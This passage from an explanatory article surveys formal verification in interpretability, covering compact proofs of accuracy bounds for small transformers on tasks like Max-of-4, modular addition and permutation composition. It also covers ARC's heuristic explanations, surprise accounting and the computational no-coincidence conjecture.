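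C then counts the sequences that the network must get right. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last token is 20, and two of the first three positions hold numbers below 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 such sequences. If the pure sequences pass the test for 47 of the 50 smaller numbers, the network must also get any mixture of those 47 right, so C counts 3 × 47² = 6,627 sequences as right. It counts the other 873 as wrong, although the network may well get many of them right.

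The proof is called cubic because the number of combinations of three tokens grows as the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million (2^25) operations, a four-millionth of the brute-force total. The average bound over the 151 networks is 95.3 percent. Gross told Filan that this step requires surprisingly little understanding. It is enough to know that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and to treat everything else as error.

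Gross and colleagues also applied their proofs to 604 networks trained on longer sequences or more tokens:

| Numbers in sequence | Vocabulary | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Best sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2^47 | 2^25 | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2^54 | 2^26 | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2^86 | 2^28 | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2^96 | 2^31 | 88.2% | 62.2% |
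| 20 | 64 | 2^148 | 2^29 | 88.4% | 56.1% |

The brute-force figures for more than four numbers are estimates, since nobody could run those proofs. The cubic proofs for 5, 10 and 20 numbers with the smaller vocabulary took less than two minutes.

C bounds each group of sequences separately, so someone who cares more about certain inputs can give the groups containing them more weight without changing the argument. The overall bound may get much worse, though, if the proof's bounds for those groups are weak.

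### Assuming the worst about everything else

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which sets the rest of the network to zero or to average values. A proof needs a stricter test, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It sets the unexplained parts to whichever values would do the most damage to the network's answer. If the answer is still right with those values, it is also right with the actual ones.

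Suppose the explained parts give the right answer a lead of 8. If the unexplained parts can change the lead by at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 5. If we only know that they can change it by at most 10, we have to count the sequence as wrong, even if the true change is tiny.

The cubic proof already uses pessimal ablation for the effects of position. It assumes the worst boost to a position's score instead of working out which position gets which boost. This loosens the bound only slightly because the position effects are small. Proofs that take less compute than the cubic one have to assume the worst about more of the network, because they can't loop over all combinations of three tokens.

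C can do less computation because attention falls off as numbers get further below the largest. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 ahead. A smaller number typically favours some wrong answer by up to about 43, but this effect is scaled by the attention that number receives. Relative to the attention on the largest number, the effect is about 13 for a number one below the largest, 1.1 for three below and 0.3 for four below. When the gap is a few steps, C can therefore use the worst case for what the smaller numbers copy, instead of looking each one up.

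The proof includes a table of the gaps to use, mostly between 1 and 5. A simple search for the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the search is part of finding the proof, so it doesn't count towards the proof's length. In this network, about 6.9 percent of sequences contain numbers too close together for the chosen gaps, and the proof counts the network as wrong on all of them.

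### The mean+diff trick

Bounding the parts of the network separately also reduces computation. The copying part of the lead depends on the largest number and the rival answer, and the direct part depends on the rival answer and the last token. Adding the two parts for every combination would again require looping over all three variables.

This simplified example has two rival answers, two possible largest numbers and two possible last tokens. Each entry is a contribution to the right answer's lead over one rival.

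| Rival answer | Copying part, for each largest number | Direct part, for each last token | Average direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 or 15 | −10 or −8 | −9 |
| B | 4 or 5 | 0 or 2 | 1 |

The true minimum lead is 4 for both rival A (14 − 10) and rival B (4 + 0). The simple shortcut adds the smallest copying part, 4, to the smallest direct part, −10, which gives −6. This combination can't occur, because the 4 belongs to rival B and the −10 to rival A. A proof that used this bound would still have to count these sequences as wrong.

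The mean+diff trick first adds the average direct part to the copying part, one rival at a time. The smallest result is 14 − 9 = 5 for A and 4 + 1 = 5 for B. The trick then subtracts 1, the most that any direct part falls below its average. The bound is 5 − 1 = 4, which is the true minimum, and we found it without looking at all three choices together.

The trick works well when a quantity varies a lot between rival answers but little between last tokens. The direct path in these networks behaves this way, mostly adding a general preference for larger answers. In principle, the trick could make a bound worse if the quantity varied mostly between last tokens instead, but the bound would still be valid.

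With this trick, the best sub-cubic proof takes about 2^21 operations, or 2 million, and its bound averages 70.2 percent. Without it, the count is still about 2^21, but the bound averages only 34.9 percent. For comparison, a network that always answered 63 would be right about 6 percent of the time.

### Replacing whole tables with their main pattern

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the three large tables in full. Gross and colleagues also tried to avoid this for the attention and direct tables. The rows of the attention table are nearly identical, so each entry is approximately a number for the last token times a number for the token it attends to. A table with exactly this form has rank one. The singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables and gives each a size, called its singular value. For the attention table, the largest singular value is about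 620 times the second largest.

C can compute the first pattern exactly and then has to bound the rest. To do this with little computation, it uses a bound on how much the entries in one row of a matrix product can differ. Suppose the first matrix has the row (1, −2) and the second has the rows (3, 4, 5) and (0, 1, 1), whose entries differ by at most 2 and 1. The bound is |1| × 2 + |−2| × 1 = 4. The actual product is (3, 2, 3), whose entries differ by at most 1, so the bound is valid but loose.

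These are the averages for the 151 networks, with the last column explained below:

| Proof | Operations | Bound | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Main pattern for attention | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Main pattern for direct path | 2^21 | 63.3% | 2^13 |
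| Main pattern for both | 2^21 | 61.0% | 2^13 |
| Attention leftovers bounded without multiplying any matrices | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |
| The same, with main pattern for direct path | 2^21 | 28.3% | 2^13 |

With a vocabulary of only 64 tokens, the shortcuts barely reduce the number of operations. One of them increases it, because C has to check that the decomposition is correct. The shortcuts would reduce it more with a larger vocabulary, since the work they avoid grows faster than the work they require.

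The proved accuracy depends heavily on the method used to bound the leftovers. If C uses only singular values to bound the leftovers of the direct path, the proved accuracy drops to about 3 in a million, or fewer than 60 of the 16.8 million sequences. The fall from 67.5 to 31.6 percent for attention has a similar cause. The worst-case errors of several matrices multiply, even though the real errors stay small.

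### Length, tightness and understanding

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies, counting variants separately: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic ones. To measure how much understanding each proof uses, they define its unexplained dimensionality as the number of values one would still have to observe to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof's assumptions about structure hold.

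Brute force uses no structure in the network, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 values. The cubic proof treats the network as the three large tables and the two small ones for position, which together have 12,800 entries, or about 2^14. If a table is known to have rank one, two lists of 64 numbers can replace its 4,096 entries, which reduces the total further.

Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter. Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that understanding is necessary for reasonably short proofs. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Part of the relationship follows from the definition, since the unexplained values are the ones a proof has to enumerate. The relationship is also clearest between the three broad groups of proofs, and there is little sign of it among the sub-cubic rows of the table. And one team's failure to find short proofs without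 understanding doesn't show that none exist.

There is also some evidence that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound at the same length. The attention table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 networks than in others. Gross and colleagues measured this closeness by the ratio of the table's first two singular values, and compared it with the share of the true accuracy that each proof recovered. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the fitted share rises from 54 percent at a ratio of 500 to 58 percent at a ratio of 700. The ratio accounts for about 41 percent of the variation between networks, and for 22 to 42 percent in the networks with longer sequences.

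Some of this trend also follows from the method. That strategy uses the largest singular value of the leftovers as its error bound, so a network with smaller leftovers should get a better bound. Still, a measure of faithfulness should give a worse score to an explanation that ignores something important, and this one does so without anyone having to judge how convincing the explanation sounds.

Across all the strategies, the pattern reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have looser bounds, because people use the extra understanding to shorten proofs, which loses detail. A fair comparison therefore has to hold proof length fixed.

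People can also learn about the network by working on the proofs. For example, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the last token must have little influence through that path. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had already learned the main algorithm by ordinary reverse engineering.

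### What the experiment leaves open

Gross and colleagues chose the simplest task they could because formal reasoning takes a lot of work. Their networks have one layer and lack two parts that most language models have. One is the rescaling step that caused trouble for the verified bracket and quotation circuits. The other is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain layer with ReLUs or similar functions. Without these parts, a few tables describe the entire network. An MLP would prevent this because one token's effect could depend on which others are present.

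Sampling is an easier way to estimate average accuracy. Testing 10,000 random sequences would normally estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, while the best sub-cubic proof can't rule out failure on nearly 30 percent of inputs. The proof does cover every input, including rare ones that a sample would miss, which Gross told Filan is one reason to want proofs. But a loose bound leaves many rare failures possible. Gross and colleagues suggest that later work could replace the worst-case assumption with a heuristic estimate of what typically happens.

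Gross and colleagues also found no way to shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying. All their proofs multiply out the copying table in full. The table is hard to summarise because the network represents 64 tokens with vectors of only 32 numbers, so it can't keep all the tokens fully separate and the copying can't be exact. Yet for nearly every token, the right entry is the largest in its row. The researchers don't know how the weights achieve this, and they think that is partly why they couldn't find a proof that takes less computation.

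Each new kind of network also needs its own reverse engineering and its own written argument. *Compact Proofs* used one argument for all 755 networks, but they all performed the same task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up that Gross worked on, calls the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task the key bottleneck to scaling.

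## Later compact proofs and the problem of accumulating error

The Max-of-4 networks contain no ReLUs. Two papers from 2024, both co-written by Gross, extended compact proofs to small networks that do.

### Adding on a circle

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLUs, and its attention is fixed so that both numbers count equally. The trained networks get all 3,481 pairs right.

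Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the ReLU layer and what comes out. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle ka, where k is one of a few frequencies. Averaging the points for a and b gives a point along the direction k(a + b)/2, or directly opposite it. The ReLU layer doubles this angle to k(a + b). The network then scores each candidate answer c in proportion to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. Researchers knew that the layer doubled the angle only from running it on every input, and nobody knew how it did so.

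Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU has its own angle φ. Leaving out scale factors, it computes ReLU(cos(s + φ)), where s = k(a + b)/2, and adds the result to the score of c with the weight cos(kc + 2φ). The angle on the output side is twice the angle on the input side, and the angles of the different ReLUs lie fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over all the ReLUs is therefore close to an integral over a full turn, from −π to π:

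∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ

To solve it, substitute θ = φ + s. The limits can stay the same, because everything repeats after a full turn. The second factor becomes cos(kc − 2s + 2θ), which expands to

cos(kc − 2s) · cos 2θ − sin(kc − 2s) · sin 2θ.

The sine part contributes nothing, because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ while sin 2θ changes sign. That leaves

cos(kc − 2s) × ∫ ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ dθ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

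which is the score the network needs. Each ReLU contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve, as in school numerical integration.

With this explanation, checking the layer takes much less computation. Running all 3,481 pairs through a layer with 512 ReLUs and vectors of 128 numbers takes about 3,481 × 512 × 128, or 228 million, operations. The new method takes time proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 operations by the same rough count. The method works because the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far the curve can be from the top of each rectangle. This limit is the same for every a, b and c, so one calculation covers all inputs.

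The resulting bound is loose. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved bound on the error is 48 to 70 percent of the integral's average size, while the true error is 3 to 5 percent. Yip and colleagues know where the rectangles are but not why the overestimates and underestimates cancel so well, so their proof can't use the cancellation. The proof also covers only this layer's arithmetic and doesn't bound the network's accuracy.

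They trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every ReLU used the same main frequency for input and output, as the explanation requires. They also found that the ReLUs use a weaker signal at twice the main frequency, which earlier studies of this task had missed. When a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, their average is close to the centre and the main signal almost vanishes. The weaker signal makes up for this by favouring the right answer in exactly those cases.

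### Choosing between two explanations

The two contradictory explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe concern networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and performing one after another is equivalent to a single rearrangement, which the network has to output. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded that each ReLU helps to rule in or out a class of results, such as those that move object 2 to position 4.

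*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual ReLUs correctly but missed how they work together. A group of ReLUs shares a small set of points, for example five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and a permutation only rearranges them. The group has at least one ReLU for each ordered pair of points. Changing the inputs changes which ReLU handles which pair, but the total over all pairs depends only on how a candidate answer differs from the right one.

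An idealised network built this way gives the right answer by the same margin on every input, so one run is enough to check it. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones, and counts the inputs where the margin is larger than this bound.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tried to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. Their explanation gave a bound of at least 95 percent for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. For roughly half of the networks, the bound was zero. Many of these departed from the explanation, for instance because some pairs of points had no ReLU. The bound averaged 91.7 percent across the 55 networks without such departures.

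A proof based on Stander's explanation gave a bound of zero for every network. This is limited evidence against the explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and they allow that they may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions in doing so. A high bound is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a bound of zero is against it. Stander's team had supported their explanation with experiments that altered parts of the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network that the explanation could not fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judged four approaches to interpretability by criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity, and called compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account.

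### Proofs from learned features

A person had to work out each of these mechanisms and write the argument. *Interactions between crosscoder features* sets out a way to automate this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A crosscoder does this for many layers at once with a single list. If the crosscoder were perfect, one could calculate the model's output from the features and skip the layers in between. A proof has to bound how imperfect it is, one layer at a time:

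error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in this layer,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 in each of ten layers, an error at the start would count 59,049 times by the end.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same unit. The proof treats each unit as if it responded only to its strongest feature, and counts the other features as error. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the strongest feature averaged only 30 percent of the total feature strength at a unit. Penalising interactions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 percent with a 20 percent increase. The bounds for a single MLP layer are then non-vacuous, meaning better than what we know without a proof, but the bound for the whole model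 is still vacuous.

### How small errors add up

Gross told Filan that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into error terms. Checking the idealised permutation network takes very little computation, and the rest goes into showing that the real network is close to it.

Suppose 10,000 small leftovers in a network each change an answer's score by either e or −e. If they all have the same sign, they change it by 10,000e. If the signs are independent coin flips, most of the changes cancel and the typical total is √10,000 × e = 100e. A total beyond 500e in either direction would occur less than once in a million. But a proof can't assume that the signs are independent, so it has to either allow for 10,000e or examine the leftovers. If they vary with the input, examining them can take as long as brute force.

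Gross and colleagues call leftovers with no known pattern "structureless noise". In Max-of-4, the attention table is a product of four matrices. The remainder after removing the main patterns looks nearly random, and the entries in any row differ by at most about 1.8. Finding that number requires multiplying the matrices together. A faster method bounds the matrices one after another and gives about 97, because each step uses the worst case, in which the next matrix amplifies the existing errors as much as possible. The same kind of compounding made some of the Max-of-4 accuracy bounds worthless, although the true errors were small.

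Multiplying a few matrices together is feasible even in a large model. But Gross explained to Filan that when there are ReLUs between the matrices, the proof has to cover all the ways the ReLUs might interact, which is about as much work as running the model on every input.

Better proof methods can't remove all of this error, because the readable stand-ins really do make some of it. Ladner and Althoff searched for inputs on which GPT-2's stand-ins do badly, and the errors they found grew in the later layers, as the proved bounds did.

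### Can compact proofs scale?

One response is to look for more structure in the network. Gross told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening the modular addition proof, he discovered something about the network that he hadn't understood. Even a simple fact can help, such as that attention weights must add up to one. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a proof ignores this and lets each weight vary separately, its worst case is impossible, because it gives every distracting token its largest weight and the relevant token its smallest.

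But some noise may have no structure to find. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so a network can store features along them with little interference. Confirming this for a particular set of directions requires comparing every pair. Gross said in early 2025 that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the directions had been chosen systematically.

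Another response is to train networks that are easier to prove things about. Gross was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no function. Fine-tuning can't remove noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere in the network, so for that noise he suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones. Results so far are mixed. Retraining one GPT-2 stand-in tightened Ladner and Althoff's bound for it and left it with 81 percent fewer active features, but didn't change GPT-2 itself. The interaction penalty likewise changes the crosscoder and not the model. Researchers have also trained language models in which most weights are zero, though to make their circuits readable rather than to prove bounds.

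AI systems could also write the proofs. In the same interview, Gross judged that the models of early 2025 were nearly good enough to write long, routine proofs about ordinary software. Models have since helped produce far harder proofs, including the one of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, so writing proofs by hand no longer looks like a lasting obstacle. An AI could also search for structure that people have missed. But it can't find a short proof of a tight bound if none exists, and none may exist for structureless noise. Gross, like Tegmark, would rather prove things about ordinary code that AI systems write than about the AI systems themselves.

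The last option is to give up worst-case bounds. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in a leftover table and inferring that the rest are probably small too. Gross thought this could be very promising but had not tried it. But the same matrix can appear in several paths through the network, so errors in different paths may not be independent. ARC goes further and regards proof as too strict a standard for large networks. It wants to estimate what a network does by assuming that unexplained errors are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. In the example with 10,000 leftovers, that gives a total error of 100e instead of 10,000e.

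Gross and ARC disagree less than this might suggest. Gross told Filan that he doesn't expect proofs about the models companies deploy, unless developers train those models to be easier to interpret or the proof amounts to running the model on every input, with a few near-identical cases merged. He sees no fundamental obstacle to such proofs if developers are willing to change the model and bear the cost, as they might be when the stakes are extremely high, but he expects the work to be very difficult. So far the accuracy bounds cover only one-layer networks on small mathematical tasks, which is little evidence that such proofs would be feasible for large models, even specially trained ones.

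A relaxed standard can also miss rare failures that matter. Gross gives the example of a proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". Such a proof also rules out any attack that lets an outsider run arbitrary code, because that code could print something. Showing only that unwanted printing is very rare doesn't rule out these attacks, since an attacker would look for the rare case. An estimate that treats errors as independent has the same weakness. If something makes all 10,000 leftovers add up in the same direction, the real error is 100 times the estimate.

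## Heuristic explanations and how their quality is measured in bits

Mathematicians have long reasoned about prime numbers by assuming that facts are unrelated until someone shows otherwise. ARC's heuristic explanations rely on the same assumption about the errors in a network, and ARC wants to turn this reasoning into an algorithm.

### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², so there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, name the principle behind this step:

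E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y], unless someone has pointed out a relation between X and Y.

Only this step is a guess, and it can be revised. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Accounting for other divisors lowers the estimate, but all the known corrections together still raise the first guess by about 30 percent. For pairs x and x + 1, the same first guess gives just as many prime pairs, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

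An estimate can also be off by chance. The simple formula predicts about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. A probability can allow for chance, but not for a relation that nobody has noticed. For example, until it accounts for even numbers, the heuristic assigns probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers that are both prime, when the only such pair is 2 and 3.

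Fermat's last theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, is a test case with a known answer. Christiano and colleagues treat being a sum of two nth powers and being an nth power as independent properties of a number. For n = 4, this gives a 2.8 percent chance that any solution exists. Checking one small case by hand lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent, and not counting multiples of a solution as new solutions lowers it to 1.4 percent. Two facts about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2 percent. The estimate stays small throughout, which is consistent with the theorem.

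For n = 3 the heuristic fails. It gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists and an expected count of about three among the numbers up to a million, but there are none. A formula turns any solution in cubes into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one this way. The chances for different numbers are therefore far from independent, and if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

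The method can also give a probability for questions that neither proof nor testing can answer. One example is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits, output all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 2^−256 chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent.

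People who reverse engineer networks already reason heuristically. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting unit feeds a later one. A proof about the later unit would have to show that no other unit cancels the earlier one's signal. Researchers instead assume there is no such "anti-curve" unit unless someone finds one.

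### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator, G, is a program that takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess for Y, written G(Y | Π). Unlike a proof checker, which gives no answer until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator always returns a guess.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the best guess is 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, or 90 in total. Calculating the first digit, which is 5, should move the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which moves it back to 90. This estimator changes only the terms that someone has calculated, whereas sampling would also treat those digits as evidence about the others.

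Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. It should return c for any constant c, and its estimate for aX + bY should be a times its estimate for X plus b times its estimate for Y. Given a proof that X is at least zero, its estimate for X must not be negative. Its estimates shouldn't change when irrelevant arguments are added, or when arguments are repeated or reordered. It should also presume independence. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

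A simple estimator that takes the midpoint between the proved bounds can give inconsistent estimates. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives 1/2 for each, which adds up to 2.

Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, follows chosen correlations through a calculation and sets all the others to zero. It has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariance (here, the average product) is 0.9 for X and Y and also for Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the method uses zero, and the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² comes out as

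1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2.

A square can't have a negative average. Using 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the missing covariance gives 0.42, which is possible. But similar failures occur with relations among more variables, and Christiano and colleagues know of no way to fix those without exponential computation.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC looked for a further property that might narrow the search. The idea is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could correct any error it could predict. One way to write this, where Π′ is a part of Π, is

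G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen only the first digit should expect its estimate after seeing the second digit to be 90.5, the same as its current estimate. But a programmer could satisfy the rule by adding a special case for questions about the estimator's own output. The rule also gives little guidance on how to estimate simple quantities.

ARC then tried a version called accuracy, which requires the errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors over a distribution of problems. Linear regression achieves this, but for one natural problem, finding the right weights is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

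The other test problem was the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 0), the permanent is 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The permanent of a large matrix has far too many terms to add up, so ARC considered estimates that use only the row totals, only the column totals or only the grand total. For the matrix above, these estimates are 4, 2.5 and 4.5. A natural way to combine them is 4 × 2.5 / 4.5, or about 2.2, but this formula fails the accuracy test on every natural distribution of matrices. The regression formula passes, but it can give a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries. ARC therefore rejected accuracy and left open how to state the principle.

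People can build an estimator by hand for a particular network even without a general one, as Gabriel Wu did at ARC for the Max-of-4 transformer. His estimate roughly follows the cubic proof, but approximates each error instead of using its worst-case bound. ARC reports that the estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. This suggests that much of the gap between the cubic bound and the true accuracy came from worst cases that don't occur. Unlike a proved lower bound, the estimate could be too high.

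### Counting surprise

A proof's length and the tightness of its bound are in different units, so it isn't obvious how much tightness a shorter proof is worth. ARC's surprise accounting measures both sides of a heuristic explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

An event with probability p has log2(1/p) bits of surprise. The first term counts the choices in the explanation that had to be correct but have no known reason for being correct.

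ARC's example is a circuit with eight true/false inputs. Each half of the circuit passes all eight through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. The explanation first specifies that the final gate is an OR, which takes 1 bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

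The next step is to compare the NOT gates in the two halves. On the eight wires that carry the inputs, a NOT appears in one half exactly where it is missing in the other. On the seven later pairs of wires, both halves have NOTs in the same places. Noticing this takes 15 bits, one for each pair. The correlation between corresponding wires is then −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at every layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125.

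The last pattern is that wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. This pattern takes 7 bits to describe. "Not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)", so one half always outputs the opposite of the other, and the final OR must be TRUE.

| What someone has noticed | Explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
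| The NOT gates follow a pattern too | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The halves are opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is a proof, but the two before it are not. ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its opposite, so there is no reason to expect an explanation shorter than 23 bits. Trying all 256 inputs would also be a proof, but a poor explanation, because it doesn't show why each one comes out TRUE. Christiano and colleagues had already suggested scoring explanations in roughly this way, by subtracting an argument's length from the logarithm of the probability it gives.

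ARC hopes to find explanations of networks automatically by using gradient descent to reduce the total. In the circuit, however, noticing the NOT pattern lowers the total by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the final explanation depends on it. For a search guided only by the total, this step would barely register as progress.

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, a way of choosing a model for some data by finding the smallest total of the bits needed to write down the model and the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help. For the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, the best model by that measure would be "always TRUE", which is very short but doesn't mention any gates. Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and measures how well someone has explained its behaviour, but the two methods treat memorised data similarly. If a network has stored random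 phone numbers and nothing shorter accounts for its answers, the list itself is a good enough explanation.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

Searching for such explanations only makes sense if they exist. *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?* (Gowers, 2023) defends a "no-miracle" principle, which says that a surprising mathematical statement, if sufficiently natural, is true only if there is a reason for it. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10 percent, there should be some explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

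The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. The heuristic reason is that the two remainders should be equally common among primes and their powers combined. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1, so the primes must lean towards 3. When ARC wrote about this example, the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the code released in November also proves a generalisation of the hypothesis, which may cover part of what that proof assumed.

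Another heuristic treats whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors as an independent coin flip, which predicts that the two kinds of numbers nearly balance. Winer noted in ARC's research overview that this independence was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

Christiano and colleagues also sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They judged their own arguments without a formal standard, and they warn against taking the figure too seriously.

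ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns the idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. Take a circuit with 3n bits in and 3n bits out, and call it special if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) such inputs, and each has about a 2^−n chance of giving such an output. If the circuit behaves like a random function, the probability that it is special is therefore about

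(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10 that is less than one in 10^444. Some circuits are special for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit. The conjecture is that every special circuit is special for a reason that someone could point out. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker that reads a circuit and polynomial-length advice, and that some advice makes it accept each special circuit, while no advice makes it accept 99 percent of random circuits.

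If the 99 were 100, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 1 percent of leeway lets the checker accept a circuit whose structure only makes it plausible that the circuit is special. An earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, turned out to be trivial because a checker could ignore the advice and test a few random inputs.

Little evidence supports the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small special circuits, the reason they were special was obvious, but small circuits have little room for obscure structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that with one more plausible assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself, so refuting one of those would count against the original. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from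 the standard axioms of mathematics. If the conjecture is false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in its sense and change direction.

Circuits of this kind are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random function. If k is the correlation between the values that two inputs produce at one layer, the correlation at the next layer is a weighted average of 1, k, k², k³ and so on. The weights in this average depend on the network's activation function (the fixed function each unit applies). For ReLU, the weight on 1 is 1/π, or about 0.32. Even unrelated inputs therefore produce correlated values, and after many layers the network produces similar outputs for nearly all inputs. Shifting ReLU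 down by about 0.4 makes its average over bell-curve inputs zero, which removes the weight on 1, so the correlation shrinks towards zero instead.

Dunbar and Aaronson then propose a version of the conjecture for networks that use tanh, an activation function whose average is already zero. Each network has n inputs, all −1 or 1, and n outputs. The property, which is supposed to be rare, is that no input makes every output negative. As stated, it doesn't look rare. Each of the 2^n inputs has a 2^−n chance of making every output negative, so by the same calculation as for SHA-256, about 1/e, or 37 percent, of random networks should have the property. The checker would have to accept all of these, but it may accept only 1 percent of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

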